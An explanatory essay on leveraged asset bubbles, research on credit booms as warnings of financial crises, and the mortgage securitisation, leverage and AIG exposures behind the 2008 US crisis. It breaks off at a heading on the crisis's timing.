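Alan Greenspan, whose warning about share prices came more than three years early, told CNBC in 2013 that "a bubble in and of itself doesn't give you a crisis". He had come to think that the dangerous bubbles were the leveraged ones. *Leveraged bubbles* (Jordà, Schularick and Taylor, 2015) tested this idea on 17 countries from 1870 to 2013.

The study counted a bubble when an asset's price, after inflation, rose more than one standard deviation above its trend and then fell by more than 15% within three years. This definition compares prices with their trend rather than with fundamental value, and because it requires a later fall, nobody could apply it during a boom. Dropping that requirement changed the results little.

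They found that 37 recessions since the Second World War followed a bubble in shares alone, and seven of those came with a financial crisis. A crisis also came with 11 of the 18 recessions that followed bubbles in both shares and housing, but with only two of the 26 that followed no bubble.

Jordà and colleagues then compared how economies recovered from recessions, depending on whether credit had grown faster than average in the preceding expansion. The middle column below shows average outcomes for the full sample. The right-hand column covers only recessions after World War II and adjusts for differences in earlier growth, inflation, interest rates and other conditions.

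| Before the recession | Output per person after five years, compared with the peak | Output lost after five years, compared with a similar recession without a bubble (post-war) |
|---|---|---|
| No bubble | +6.1% | – |
| Share bubble, slower credit growth | +4.8% | 0.8 points |
| Share bubble, faster credit growth | +2.5% | 1.5 points |
| Housing bubble, slower credit growth | +4.2% | 4.3 points |
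| Housing bubble, faster credit growth | −1.9% | 7.5 points |

Five years after the start of a recession that followed a housing bubble with fast credit growth, the average economy was still poorer than when the recession began. The post-war losses after share bubbles are too small to distinguish from zero. There were few housing bubbles, so the difference between the last two rows is less certain than it looks.

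Debt makes the recession worse partly because banks that lose money on loans lend less to everyone, as Kindleberger described. Borrowers who can still pay also cut their spending to reduce their debts, which lowers other people's incomes.

A share bubble financed by a very large business credit boom could be much more harmful than the table suggests. The table's results seem to show that share bubbles are fairly harmless even with debt, whereas Greenwood and colleagues found the combination of business debt and share prices dangerous. But the two studies set very different thresholds. Jordà and colleagues count credit growth as fast if it is above average, and they measure all bank lending, much of which is mortgages. The business red zone requires one of the largest increases in business debt in the sample.

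### Household debt and the price of bank shares

Household debt has been the better predictor of a weak economy. Atif Mian, Amir Sufi and Emil Verner studied 30 countries from 1960 to 2012 and found that growth in household debt preceded several years of slower economic growth. Professional forecasters overestimated growth at the end of these booms, which suggests that they overlooked the danger.

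Output also grew more slowly after a country was in the household red zone. It grew by a total of 5.8% over the next three years, compared with 10.2% after a year in which household debt and house prices had both grown at middling rates. Greenwood and colleagues cite research by Kirti, who found that fast credit growth preceded weak economic growth only if lending standards had fallen.

Bank shareholders have strong reasons to notice a dangerous credit boom, because they lose first when loans go bad. *Credit Expansion and Neglected Crash Risk*, by Matthew Baron and Wei Xiong (2017), examines bank shares in 20 developed countries from 1920 to 2012. After rapid credit growth, bank shares were more likely to crash. If shareholders had understood this, they would have paid less for the shares and earned a higher average return as compensation for the risk. Instead, average returns were lower.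 After the fastest 5% of credit expansions, bank shares returned about 37% less than a safe investment over the next three years.

This is a forecast of negative returns, the kind of evidence that Fama said did not exist. The result also supports the view that lenders miss the risk rather than knowingly leave it to others, because shareholders who expected a government to rescue the bank's creditors would still not overpay for its shares. However, the most extreme expansions are few and cluster in time, so the 37% figure is imprecise.

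### Credit booms that end well

Most credit booms do not end in a crisis. In *When to Lean Against the Wind?* (2017), Richter, Schularick and Wachtel identified 112 booms in 17 countries between 1870 and 2013. They defined a boom as a period when inflation-adjusted credit per person was well above the level its own history would have predicted three years earlier. Only 29 of the booms (26%) led to a banking crisis during the boom or within three years of its peak.

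Output, investment and share prices had grown about as fast in the booms that ended well as in those that ended badly. Banks' capital, their own money as a proportion of their assets, was also similar. The clearest differences were in house prices and the ratio of banks' loans to their deposits. In the bad booms, house prices were 1.3 standard deviations above their expected level and the loan-to-deposit ratio was 1.1 above, compared with 0.3 for both in the other booms.

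The loan-to-deposit ratio matters because it indicates how much a bank relies on funding other than deposits. A bank with deposits of 100 and loans of 130 has to find at least 30 elsewhere. It usually borrows from investors, who may refuse to renew their loans at the first sign of trouble. Most depositors have less reason to withdraw their money because of deposit insurance.

Richter and colleagues also tested how well an observer could have told good booms from bad ones at the start. The boom's initial size alone gave a score of 0.65, and adding house prices and the loan-to-deposit ratio raised it to 0.83.

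They then estimated the equation from data up to 1999 and applied it to 11 booms that began in 2000 or later. It gave all five booms that ended in a crisis more than a 45% chance of doing so, and five of the other six a lower chance. This result is less impressive because 45% could be identified as the right dividing line only in hindsight. The estimate was 43% for Norway, which had no crisis, and 47% for Italy, which had one. The highest estimate, 91%, was for Australia, whose boom did not end in a crisis.

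### What counts as credit

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks, promotes a warning measure called the credit-to-GDP gap, which is the ratio of private debt to GDP minus that ratio's long-run trend. If debt is 150% of GDP and the trend is 138%, the gap is 12 percentage points. International banking rules suggest that regulators consider requiring extra capital from banks when the gap exceeds 2 points, and the suggested amount reaches its maximum at 10 points.

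The gap can widen without any new lending. If debt is 120 and GDP is 100, a 5% fall in GDP raises the ratio from 120% to 126%, so the measure may indicate a boom during a recession. The gap can also look much the same in a developing country that is gaining access to banks as in one that is borrowing recklessly. In early 2016 the BIS put China's gap at about 30 points, three times the level at which extra capital for banks reaches its maximum, but China had no systemic banking crisis in the next three years.

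The trend is also difficult to estimate, because the usual smoothing method can create cycles that are not in the original data. Richter and colleagues avoided the method for that reason, but when they did use it, they found that house prices were still a useful warning. The problem therefore affects the exact size and date of a boom more than the general link between credit and crises.

It also matters whose lending a measure includes. The long series that Schularick and Taylor began covers only lending by banks and similar institutions, and Jordà and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out a good deal of US and British credit before 2008. Suppose companies' debt to banks rises from 40% to 42% of GDP in three years, while their debt to non-bank lenders rises from 30% to 38%. A bank-only series shows an increase of 2 percentage points, but the full increase is 10, which is enough for the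 business red zone if share prices have also soared. Greenwood and colleagues included bonds and other loans wherever they had the data, so their measure is better suited to a boom financed outside the banks. However, they counted a crisis only when banks were in trouble.

### Why a useful warning is often wrong

A warning about a rare event can be wrong most of the time even if it distinguishes dangerous years from safe ones well. Crises began in about 4% of the years in the red-zone data. At that rate, 1,000 years would include 40 crises. A warning that came before 60% of crises and only 10% of calm years would be right 24 times and wrong 96 times.

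- Of the 40 crisis years, 24 follow a warning.
- Of the 960 calm years, 96 also follow a warning.

Of the 120 warnings, only 24 (20%) are right. They are still informative, because the risk without a warning is just 1.8% (16 crises in 880 years). The accuracy of a warning depends as much on how common crises are as on the quality of the signal. If crises began in half of all years, the same warning would be right 86% of the time.

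Forecasters can make warnings more reliable by issuing fewer of them, but they then miss more crises. Greenwood and colleagues measured this trade-off by comparing the red zone with a looser "yellow zone", which requires debt growth in the top two-fifths and price growth in the top two-thirds.

| Warning | Country-years with a warning | Share with a crisis within three years | Crises with a warning in the three years before |
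|---|---|---|---|
| Both red zones at once | 19 | 79% | 7 of 44 |
| Business red zone | 75 | 45% | 20 of 50 |
| Household red zone | 114 | 37% | 21 of 44 |
| Either red zone | 170 | 36% | 32 of 50 |
| Either yellow zone | 515 | 20% | 41 of 50 |

Whether to act on a warning depends on the costs. If it is right with probability p, acting is worthwhile when

p × (harm avoided if a crisis was coming) > (1 − p) × (cost of acting needlessly)

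If the chance of a crisis is 20%, the harm that preventive action would avoid must be more than four times the harm done by acting needlessly for the action to be worthwhile. At 45%, the ratio needs to exceed only about 1.2.

Greenwood and colleagues think early action is usually justified, partly because economies grew at close to their normal rate after false alarms. But that growth is weak evidence of how much harm acting on those alarms would have done. For example, Bordo (2017), in *An Historical Perspective on Financial Stability and Monetary Policy Regimes*, argues that Sweden's central bank caused a recession when it tried to restrain a housing boom in 2010. Requiring banks to hold more capital may do less harm than raising interest rates for everyone, so whether early action is justified depends on the remedy as well as the warning signal.

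### Are credit-driven crises the exception?

Bordo doubts that credit booms are the main cause of financial crises. He examined 15 advanced countries from 1880 and counted a credit boom when the ratio of credit to GDP grew by more than 5% a year over three years and later fell for at least two. Only 22.6% of the booms peaked within a year of a banking crisis, and 3.7% peaked within a year of one in which output fell by 5%. He argues that many serious crises had no credit-driven asset boom before them, and that the Great Depression and the 2008 crisis were "perfect storms" with several causes.

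His percentages are weaker evidence against the other studies than they appear, because they measure the share of booms that peaked within a year of a crisis, not the share of crises that followed a boom. Very severe crises are so rare that few booms would peak near one even if a credit boom had preceded every such crisis. He also included booms that peaked the year after a crisis. When he counted only those that peaked in the year of the crisis or the year before, the figure dropped from 22.6% to 7.5%. In most of his cases, therefore, the ratio of credit to GDP peaked after the crisis had begun, so dating a boom by its peak hides much of the build-up.

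Bordo also suspects that one or two extreme episodes explain the statistical results. The red-zone study gives reason to doubt this. Its data start in 1950, so they exclude the Depression. When Greenwood and colleagues ended the analysis in 2000 and so excluded the 2008 crisis too, the business result barely changed and the household result became stronger.

He has better evidence for his claim that crises have different causes. Before the Second World War, 13 of the 23 recessions with a financial crisis in the study by Jordà and colleagues had no bubble in shares or houses. The US panic of 1907, for example, began with speculation in copper. After the war, only two of 23 had no such bubble. In the red-zone data, nine of the 50 crises came without even a yellow-zone warning, but seven of those followed soon after an earlier crisis, before prices and lending had much time to recover.

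The risk that a credit boom ends in a crisis has also varied with regulation. Based on figures from Richter and colleagues, about 43% of credit booms before the Second World War ended in a crisis, compared with about 18% afterwards. Governments controlled banks tightly for several decades after the war, and between the war and 1980 there were many booms but few crises. An average over 140 years may therefore be a poor estimate of the risk under any particular set of rules.

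### A window of several years

None of these studies makes it possible to predict the date of a crisis. After a year in the business red zone, the chance of a crisis was 13% within one year, 27% within two, 45% within three and 48% within four. The risk was therefore high in each of the first three years, and no single year stood out.

The economy usually still looks healthy when the warning comes. Output grew by 4.2% on average in the year after a country was in the business red zone, the same as when debt and share prices had both grown at middling rates. None of the 75 country-years in the zone was followed by a fall in output of 2% or more the next year, but 40% were followed by one within four years.

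Regulators can use this delay to strengthen the banks, but it makes things harder for investors betting on a crash, because there will most likely be no crisis in the first year and they will lose money.

The choice of window also affects which warnings count as correct. Richter and colleagues classify a British credit boom that began in 2000 as having ended well, because Britain's 2007 banking crisis came too long after the boom's peak. The United States entered the household red zone in 2002 and stayed there until 2006. Greenwood and colleagues estimate that the country's chance of a crisis within three years rose from 31% to 51% over that time, allowing for booms in other countries. The crisis began in 2007, so the American warnings of 2002 and 2003 were false alarms by their three-year rule.

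## The debt behind the 2008 crisis

American homeowners' mortgage debt almost doubled from $5.3 trillion in 2001 to $10.5 trillion in 2007, according to the January 2011 report of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official US inquiry. Slate's *Hock Around the Clock* quotes more figures from the report. Total household debt rose from 80% of disposable income in 1993 to almost 130% by mid-2006, and mortgages made up more than three-quarters of the increase. Mortgage debt per household rose by 63% between 2001 and 2007, to $149,500, while wages hardly grew. The per-household figure seems to leave out households without a mortgage, because $10.5 trillion divided by $149,500 is about 70 million households, far fewer than the country had.

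Lenders sold most of the riskiest loans to investors, many of whom borrowed to buy them. A single mortgage could therefore support several layers of debt.

### Borrowers who needed prices to rise

Many owners borrowed against the gains on their houses. Suppose a family buys a house for 200 with a loan of 160, and the price rises to 300. The family can take out a new loan of 240, repay the old one and keep 80 in cash. If the price then falls back to 200, they owe 40 more than the house is worth. If they had kept the original loan, the house would still be worth 40 more than they owed. Americans withdrew $2 trillion from their homes by refinancing between 2000 and 2007. In 2006 alone they withdrew $334 billion, more than seven times as much as in 1996.

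Lenders also accepted riskier borrowers and looser terms. In the early 2000s most new mortgages met the standards of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that Congress had set up to buy home loans and guarantee securities made from them. Subprime loans went to people with poor credit records, and Alt-A loans went to people with good records but on looser terms, often without proof of income. *Understanding the Securitization of Subprime Mortgage Credit* (Ashcraft and Schuermann, 2008), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York report, gives figures for both types of loan.

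| | 2001 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| New subprime loans | $190 billion | $600 billion |
| New Alt-A loans | $60 billion | $400 billion |
| Both as a share of all new mortgages | 12% | 40% |
| Securities issued as a share of new subprime loans | 46% | 75% |
| Securities issued as a share of new Alt-A loans | 19% | 91% |
| Securitised subprime loans with full proof of income | 72% | 58% |
| Securitised Alt-A loans with full proof of income | 35% | 16% |
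| Securitised subprime loans with a hidden second mortgage | 3% | 28% |

About 69% of the securitised subprime loans made in 2006 were "2/28" mortgages, which have a fixed interest rate for two years and a floating one for the next 28. For a typical loan of $225,000 in one pool that Ashcraft and Schuermann examined, the payment started at $1,701 a month and would rise by 26% within 31 months even if market interest rates did not change. A borrower who had spent 40% of their income on the mortgage would then spend 50%. If the loan also let the borrower pay only interest for the first five years, the proportion would rise to 58%.

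Few of these borrowers could expect their incomes to rise that fast. Ashcraft and Schuermann think lenders expected borrowers to refinance before the payment went up, which makes the loans speculative finance in Minsky's sense. Some loans were closer to Ponzi finance. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that nearly one in ten people who took out a mortgage in 2005 and 2006 chose an "option" loan, which allowed payments so low that the debt grew every month.

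Both kinds of borrower needed house prices to keep rising, or at least not to fall, because a lender will not refinance a loan that exceeds the value of the house. Ashcraft and Schuermann cite an estimate that 22% of subprime borrowers had no equity in their homes by March 2007. A 10% fall in prices would have raised that share to about half.

### One pool of mortgages

In the second quarter of 2006, New Century Financial, the second-largest subprime lender, made 3,949 loans worth $881 million. A subsidiary of Goldman Sachs bought them and sold them to a trust, a separate legal entity that existed only to hold them. The trust paid for the loans by selling claims on the borrowers' payments. It ranked these claims in slices, so that losses fell on the lowest slice first and reached the next one only when the lowest had nothing left.

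| Rating of slice | Amount | Share of pool | Starts to lose money when pool losses exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | $699 million | 79.35% | 20.65% |
| AA | $81 million | 9.20% | 11.45% |
| A | $43 million | 4.90% | 6.55% |
| BBB | $30 million | 3.45% | 3.10% |
| BB | $15 million | 1.70% | 1.40% |
| Unrated | $12 million | 1.40% | 0% |

Nearly four-fifths of a pool of subprime loans therefore had the highest rating. Excess interest gave investors a second cushion. The borrowers paid 8.3% on average, while interest to investors and other costs came to about 6.2%, which left the trust roughly 2.1% of the pool a year to cover losses before any slice lost money.

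In August 2007 the pool's record of missed payments pointed to eventual losses of 8.6%, or 17.2% if borrowers could no longer refinance. Ignoring the interest cushion, a loss of 8.6% would wipe out every slice rated BBB or lower and about two-fifths of the A slices. A loss of 17.2% would wipe out all of the A slices too, and about three-fifths of the AA slices. The AAA slices would lose nothing in either case.

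A second round of slicing produced much more fragile securities. Banks pooled lower-rated slices from many trusts into a collateralised debt obligation (CDO) and sold new slices of that pool. CDOs can hold many kinds of debt, but the share built from other sliced securities grew from 2.6% in 1998 to 55% in 2006, according to figures from the rating agency Moody's cited in *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009).

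BBB slices are poor collateral for a CDO. In the New Century pool, these slices lose nothing until pool losses reach 3.10% and are worthless once losses reach 6.55%. A CDO that holds one such slice from each of 100 trusts is safe only if heavy losses are confined to a few pools.

### How independence makes a slice look safe

Suppose two mortgages each have a 10% chance of default, and a senior slice loses money only if both default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of a loss is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If the two mortgages always default together, the chance is 10%, and slicing does not reduce the senior investor's chance of a loss.

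Waldmann (2010), in *Find the Mistake*, quotes a larger example from a book by Robert Pozen. A pool contains 100 mortgages, each of which pays 1 or defaults and pays nothing. The chance of default is 5%. There are 100 slices, and the tenth from the bottom pays 1 unless ten or more mortgages default. If the defaults are independent, the chance that this slice fails is

1 − Σ (k = 0 to 9) C(100, k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(100 − k) = 2.8%

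where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k mortgages out of 100. A bank can then take the tenth slice from each of 100 such pools, combine them in a CDO and slice that in the same way. The tenth slice of the CDO fails only if ten or more of its 100 ingredients do. With independent defaults, the chance is 0.05%, or about one in 1,800.

This result depends almost entirely on the assumptions:

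| Assumption about the mortgages | Chance that the tenth slice of a pool fails | Chance that the tenth slice of the CDO fails |
|---|---|---|
| 5% default, independently | 2.8% | 0.05% |
| 6% default, independently | 7.8% | 25% |
| 5% default on average: 20% in a national slump, 3.3% otherwise | 10.2% | 10.0% |

In the second row, an error of one percentage point makes the CDO slice about 450 times more likely to fail. In the last row, the average default rate is still 5%, but there is a one-in-ten chance of a slump that affects every pool. In a slump, nearly all the tenth slices fail together, so combining them in a CDO gives almost no extra protection.

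The table exaggerates the mistake, because the rating agencies allowed for some dependence. Coval and colleagues used a simplified version of the industry's method to simulate 40 pools of 100 bonds, with defaults correlated within each pool but not between pools. They combined the middle slices of the 40 pools into a CDO, whose middle slice qualified for a AAA rating. When they raised the bonds' chance of default from 5% to 7.5%, the slice's rating fell to the lowest investment grade. At 10%, it lost half of its expected payout, while the senior slices of the original pools lost only 0.01% of theirs.

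Subprime lending on this scale was so new that nobody had the data to rule out an error of a few percentage points. The rating agencies also had little reason to look for one, because the banks that arranged the deals paid for the ratings. Moody's earned 44% of its 2006 revenue from rating structured finance products. About 60% of these products worldwide were rated AAA, compared with less than 1% of corporate bonds.

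A AAA slice could also be a worse investment than a AAA corporate bond even if its rating was accurate. Coval and colleagues compare such slices to catastrophe bonds, because they fail only when the whole economy is in serious trouble and investors are losing money on their other investments too. The slices paid slightly more interest than bonds with the same rating, so many buyers thought they were a bargain, but the extra interest was too little to compensate for the risk of losses in such a crisis.

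### Long loans and overnight money

Securitisation should have moved mortgage risk to investors who could hold it for the long term, such as pension funds. But many AAA slices ended up with banks and other institutions that had borrowed short-term to buy them. Merrill Lynch discovered that it held $55 billion of supposedly very safe mortgage securities. The chief executive of Citigroup told the Commission that a $40 billion position in such securities would "not in any way have excited my attention".

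The low interest on the safest slices explains why these institutions borrowed so much. One AAA slice of the New Century pool paid 0.15 percentage points more than the rate at which large banks lent to each other. An investor without debt would have little interest in so small a margin, but a bank that can borrow at that rate and has leverage of 30 to 1 adds 30 × 0.15%, or 4.5% a year, to the return on its own money.

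Investment banks borrowed through repo, often overnight. Companies and banks also sold commercial paper, which is debt that usually falls due within days or months. Money-market funds lent heavily through both. Savers treated these funds like bank accounts because they could withdraw at any time and expected to get back every dollar they put in, but the government did not insure the funds as it does bank deposits.

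Banks also set up separate companies that bought mortgage securities with money raised by selling commercial paper. Accounting rules often kept these companies off the bank's balance sheet, even if the bank had promised to lend to them when they could not sell new paper. Suppose a bank has equity of 100 and assets of 1,500, and its separate company has assets of 500. The bank reports leverage of 15 to 1. If investors stop buying the paper and the bank has to take the assets back, its leverage rises to 20 to 1, and it has to raise 500 just as lenders are becoming nervous.

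A homeowner in California might have 30 years to repay a mortgage, and the trust that held the mortgage owed its investors nothing until the borrowers paid. But an investment bank might own one of the trust's slices and use it as collateral to borrow overnight from a money-market fund. The fund could refuse to lend again the next morning. The bank could not ask the homeowner to repay early, so it would have to find another lender or sell the slice.

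Bear Stearns, the smallest of the five big investment banks, had $11.8 billion of equity and $383.6 billion of liabilities at the end of 2007, or leverage of about 34 to 1. Counting only tangible equity, leverage was 38 to 1, according to a 2010 Commission hearing. The bank was borrowing up to $70 billion overnight. If lenders had declined to renew a tenth of that, Bear would have had to find $7 billion by the next day, equal to 59% of its equity.

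The other investment banks had the same weaknesses, according to the Commission. By one measure, the five banks had leverage of up to 40 to 1 in 2007, so a fall of less than 3% in their assets could have wiped one out. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had combined leverage of 75 to 1, including the loans they guaranteed, so a loss of 1.3% would have been enough to wipe out their combined capital.

### AIG's promises

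Many banks that held AAA slices bought credit default swaps on them from American International Group (AIG), a very large insurance company, and believed they had passed on the remaining risk. By the Commission's count, AIG had $79 billion of this exposure to mortgage-related securities, and its senior managers did not understand the terms.

An ordinary insurer holds reserves against claims, but regulators did not require AIG to hold any against these swaps, according to the encyclopedia entry *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission*. AIG's customers did not ask for collateral at the start either. The hedge fund manager Kyle Bass, who had to provide collateral for nearly every such trade himself, told the Commission that AIG, Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers could not have taken on so much leverage if they had needed to do the same (Bass, 2010). If AIG had set aside just 10%, it would have needed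 $7.9 billion before it sold the last contract.

AIG expected to pay only if the securities defaulted, but many of the contracts also entitled the buyer to collateral if the securities lost market value or AIG's credit rating fell. A 10% drop in prices could therefore force AIG to find billions of dollars in cash, even if every AAA slice eventually repaid in full. In effect, AIG had the same problem as a short seller facing a margin call, although it was on the opposite side of the bet.

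### Did easy credit cause the boom?

Economists agree on most of this account but disagree about what started it. One view is that lenders became willing to lend to people they had previously refused, which pushed up house prices. *The Consequences of Mortgage Credit Expansion* (Mian and Sufi, 2008) provides the best-known evidence, comparing postcodes within the same US county. Neighbourhoods in the same county share a job market and much else, so comparing them rules out many other explanations.

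In postcodes where a large share of residents had poor credit in 1996, mortgage lending grew much faster from 2002 to 2005 than elsewhere in the same county, although incomes there grew more slowly and in some cases fell. This was the only period in 18 years when lending grew faster where incomes grew more slowly. If borrowers' prospects had been driving the boom, lending should have grown fastest where incomes did. Defaults later rose most in the postcodes where many residents had poor credit.

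Mian and Sufi found that lenders in the postcodes with the most unmet demand for credit were selling a growing share of their loans soon after making them. They concluded that moral hazard was a main culprit, because a lender that plans to sell a loan has less reason to care whether the borrower will repay. A former fraud specialist at New Century similarly told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that a good loan had changed from "one that pays" to "one that could be sold", according to *The Mortgage Machine*, a chapter of the Commission's report.

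Adelino, Schoar and Severino (2016), in *Loan originations and defaults in the mortgage crisis*, looked at individual borrowers instead of postcodes and reached a different conclusion. Borrowing had risen at every level of income and credit score, and people whose incomes had grown more were still taking out larger loans. When the crisis came, middle-income, high-income and prime borrowers all accounted for a larger share of missed payments than before.

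Both sets of results can be right, because the people who buy houses in a poor neighbourhood are not typical of its residents. If residents earn 40 on average and a few newcomers who earn 80 buy houses, lending in the postcode jumps while its average income hardly changes. But each loan went to somebody who earns twice the residents' average. Schoar and Severino add that poor neighbourhoods started with so few mortgages, and such small ones, that even fast growth there hardly changed the national total. By their figures, the share of lending that went to people with low credit scores was stable before the crisis. This is consistent with the rapid growth of subprime lending in the table above, because the table classifies loans by type and not by the borrower's score.

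Mian and Sufi replied that the incomes on mortgage applications were often false. If a broker reports an income of $80,000 for a borrower who earns $50,000, a risky loan looks like a loan to the middle class. Equitable Growth's *Mortgage fraud, income growth, and credit supply* describes their evidence that incomes were more often overstated in postcodes where few loans met the standards of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. In a sequel, also called *Loan Originations and Defaults in the Mortgage Crisis*, Adelino, Schoar and Severino answered that these overstatements did not drive any of their results.

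Fraud is a serious objection to the evidence about income, but a weaker one to the evidence about credit scores, because borrowers do not report their own scores. The rise in missed payments among people with good scores is therefore harder for the credit-supply view to explain. That view better explains why so much new lending reached neighbourhoods with falling relative incomes, and why defaults rose most there. It does not explain why investors thought the loans were worth buying.

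A few critics blame the government instead. Peter Wallison, who wrote his own dissent from the Commission's report, argued that federal housing policy had pushed Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac into risky loans, and R Street (2016) sets out his case. This is hard to accept as the main cause, because Ashcraft and Schuermann's figures show that securities with government-backed guarantees fell from 82% of new mortgage securities in 2001 to 47% in 2006. Private firms therefore gained ground while lending was getting riskier. But the two companies did add to the demand, and one of the New Century trust's AAA slices was designed so that they could buy it. The Commission's chairman, in Angelides (2011), *Testimony before the Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*, described the companies as contributors to the crisis but not a primary cause.

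### Did everyone expect prices to rise?

Adelino, Schoar and Severino think their results fit a simpler explanation, in which home buyers and lenders both believed house prices would keep rising. Christopher Foote, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen, economists at the Federal Reserve Banks of Boston and Atlanta, made the most detailed case for this view in 2012. They pointed out that many of the firms closest to the mortgage business kept much of the risk and lost heavily.

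They also cited an August 2005 forecast by analysts at Lehman Brothers, who calculated that subprime pools would lose about 17% if house prices fell by 5% a year for three years. That was close to what later happened to many pools, but the analysts called the scenario a "meltdown" and gave it a 5% chance. A written forecast like this can distinguish an honest mistake from moral hazard, because it shows that the analysts understood what a fall in prices would do but thought one was unlikely.

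Some lenders' own behaviour supports this. Golden West, an early provider of option loans, kept them instead of selling them on. It regularly simulated what would happen if house prices fell, and one of its former owners told the Commission that the loans performed exactly as predicted for 25 years. The loans later caused large losses for Wachovia, the bank that bought Golden West. Countrywide, the largest mortgage lender, also kept billions of dollars of option loans. But its chief executive, Angelo Mozilo, had warned colleagues during the boom that they could bring "financial and reputational catastrophe", so at least one lender's management saw the danger and continued anyway.

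*The Housing Boom and Bust* (Kaplan, Mitman and Violante, 2020) uses a model of the US economy to separate the effects of credit from those of beliefs. In the model, easier credit changes who owns houses but hardly affects their price. A family that cannot get a mortgage rents a similar house from a landlord. If it can suddenly borrow, it buys and the landlord sells, so the total demand for housing stays about the same. Only a change in what people expect houses to be worth produces a large boom and bust. Credit still affects leverage and foreclosures, and therefore how much damage a fall in prices does.

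The result depends on how easily houses can switch between being rented and owner-occupied. Easier credit does raise prices if landlords would not want most owner-occupied houses, or if families see renting as a poor substitute for owning. The data also do not clearly support the model. *Drivers of the Great Housing Boom-Bust*, by Cox and Ludvigson, compares direct measures of credit conditions and beliefs. Credit conditions explained much of the quarterly variation in house-price growth and helped to predict it, while beliefs predicted little.

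The two explanations may be compatible. In the model in *Beliefs, Aggregate Risk, and the U.S. Housing Boom* (Jacobson, 2025), easier credit raises prices a little, people revise their expectations upwards, and their optimism raises prices further. Credit starts the boom in this model, but beliefs cause most of the rise in prices. A study that measured beliefs at the peak would show that nearly everyone was optimistic, but it would not explain why.

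### Cheap money at home and from abroad

The Federal Reserve kept its short-term interest rate at 1% from June 2003 to June 2004 and then raised it to 5.25% over two years. John Taylor, an economist at Stanford, told the Commission that the boom in house building would have been much milder if the Fed had followed its usual pattern and set higher rates. Alan Greenspan and Ben Bernanke, the Fed's chairmen during and after the boom, replied that home buyers care about long-term mortgage rates. Mortgage rates kept falling for about a year after the Fed began raising its short-term rate.

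Taylor's argument is stronger for adjustable loans, which made up more than four-fifths of subprime lending, and for banks that relied on overnight borrowing. But subprime lending was still $600 billion in 2006, when short-term rates were above 5%, compared with $335 billion in 2003, when they were close to 1%. Low short-term rates may have helped start the boom, but they cannot explain why the riskiest lending lasted so long.

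Bernanke blamed a "global savings glut" for the low long-term rates. Governments and investors in fast-growing developing countries were saving heavily and buying safe US debt. This pushed down its interest rate, which helps to explain why investors wanted debt that seemed nearly as safe but paid a little more. Banks supplied it by cutting AAA slices out of risky mortgages.

They also help explain why house prices soared in several countries at once. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Keith Hennessey, Commissioner*, Hennessey (2011) asked how American securitisation could account for housing bubbles in Spain, Australia and the United Kingdom, which had very different mortgage systems. This is a good objection to any purely American explanation. But Australia's boom did not end in a banking crisis, so cheap money cannot fully explain the crisis either. How banks used the money and funded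 themselves must also have mattered.

The Commission's majority put most weight on these choices. It concluded that the crisis was avoidable and that the Fed in particular could have stopped the worst loans by setting lending standards, but chose not to. The majority could reach this conclusion about prevention without identifying what started the boom.

### House prices seen from 2020

By 2020 US house prices had recovered, and they had risen strongly again in some of the cities with the largest busts. Chodorow-Reich, Guren and McQuade (2022), in *The 2000s Housing Cycle With 2020 Hindsight*, argue that the episode was therefore a boom, bust and rebound, and that fundamental value played a larger role in it than most people had thought.

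The paper estimated each city's long-run fundamentals from local incomes, amenities, urbanisation and how easily builders could add houses. Cities with stronger fundamentals had faster growth in both prices and rents between 1997 and 2019. They also had larger booms, busts and rebounds, and an earlier version of the paper found that the estimates predicted foreclosures too. Rents matter here because tenants pay to live in a house now, not for the chance to sell it later. If the boom had been pure mania, there would be little reason for rents to rise most in the same cities as prices.

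Marginal Revolution's *In other words, it wasn’t much of a real estate bubble* (2021) takes the argument further than the paper by Chodorow-Reich and colleagues. In the paper's model, buyers overreact to real improvements in a city, much like the lenders in Gennaioli and Shleifer's theory, so prices rise above even the improved fundamental value. Foreclosures later push prices below that value, and prices recover as the improvements continue.

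This theory explains the rebound, which the others mostly do not address. It is less useful for judging prices in 2006, because nobody then could have known what rents and interest rates would be in 2019. It also explains little about the banks. An owner with a large down payment, a fixed interest rate and a secure job could wait for the recovery, but a borrower whose payment was about to rise by 26% could not. A 3% fall would have wiped out all the equity of an investment bank with leverage of 34 to 1.

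### Why a modest loss was enough

Banks issued about $1.28 trillion of subprime mortgage securities between 2004 and 2006. If they all lost 17%, as in the Lehman analysts' worst case, the total loss would be about $220 billion. That is less than 5% of the $5 trillion that Nasdaq shares were worth in 1999. Other mortgages added to the losses later, but the size of the losses still does not explain why there was a banking crisis in 2008 and none after Nasdaq shares fell.

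Who held the securities mattered more. Most owners of technology shares had not borrowed to buy them, so when prices fell they became poorer but could still pay their debts. The five largest investment banks had combined assets of about $4 trillion in 2007. At leverage of 30 to 1, their equity would have been only $133 billion, so even a fraction of the subprime losses could make lenders doubt whether these banks were solvent.

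Lenders also could not tell which banks had the losses. Suppose a money-market fund lends 100 overnight at 5% a year and earns 0.014 in interest. If the borrower has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing before morning, and the fund would lose 20 if it did, the expected loss is 0.02, which is more than the interest. The fund is better off not lending, even though the borrower is almost certainly sound. If it cannot tell sound borrowers from unsound ones, it has the same reason to stop lending to all of them.

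Credit default swaps spread the exposure further, because several investors could buy them on the same debt. Suppose a slice of 10 fails after investors have bought five swaps on it, each for 10. The loss on the mortgages is still 10, but the sellers of the swaps owe 50. In theory this is only a transfer, since the buyers gain what the sellers lose. But if a seller such as AIG cannot pay, banks that thought they were protected have losses as well. The US government eventually committed more than $180 billion to AIG.

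Banks short of cash had to sell whatever they could, which lowered the prices of assets that had nothing to do with subprime loans and started the balance-sheet loop. Households also cut their spending. Kaplan, Mitman and Violante estimate that the boom and bust in house prices explain about half the swing in spending on non-durable goods and services, because owners felt richer and then poorer.

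The Commission concluded that mortgage risk had become concentrated, although officials had assumed that securitisation spread it widely. Officials had little information to test that assumption. A month before Lehman Brothers failed, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York was still trying to find out who would be exposed through the firm's more than 900,000 derivatives contracts.

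## Why the 2008 crash came when it did

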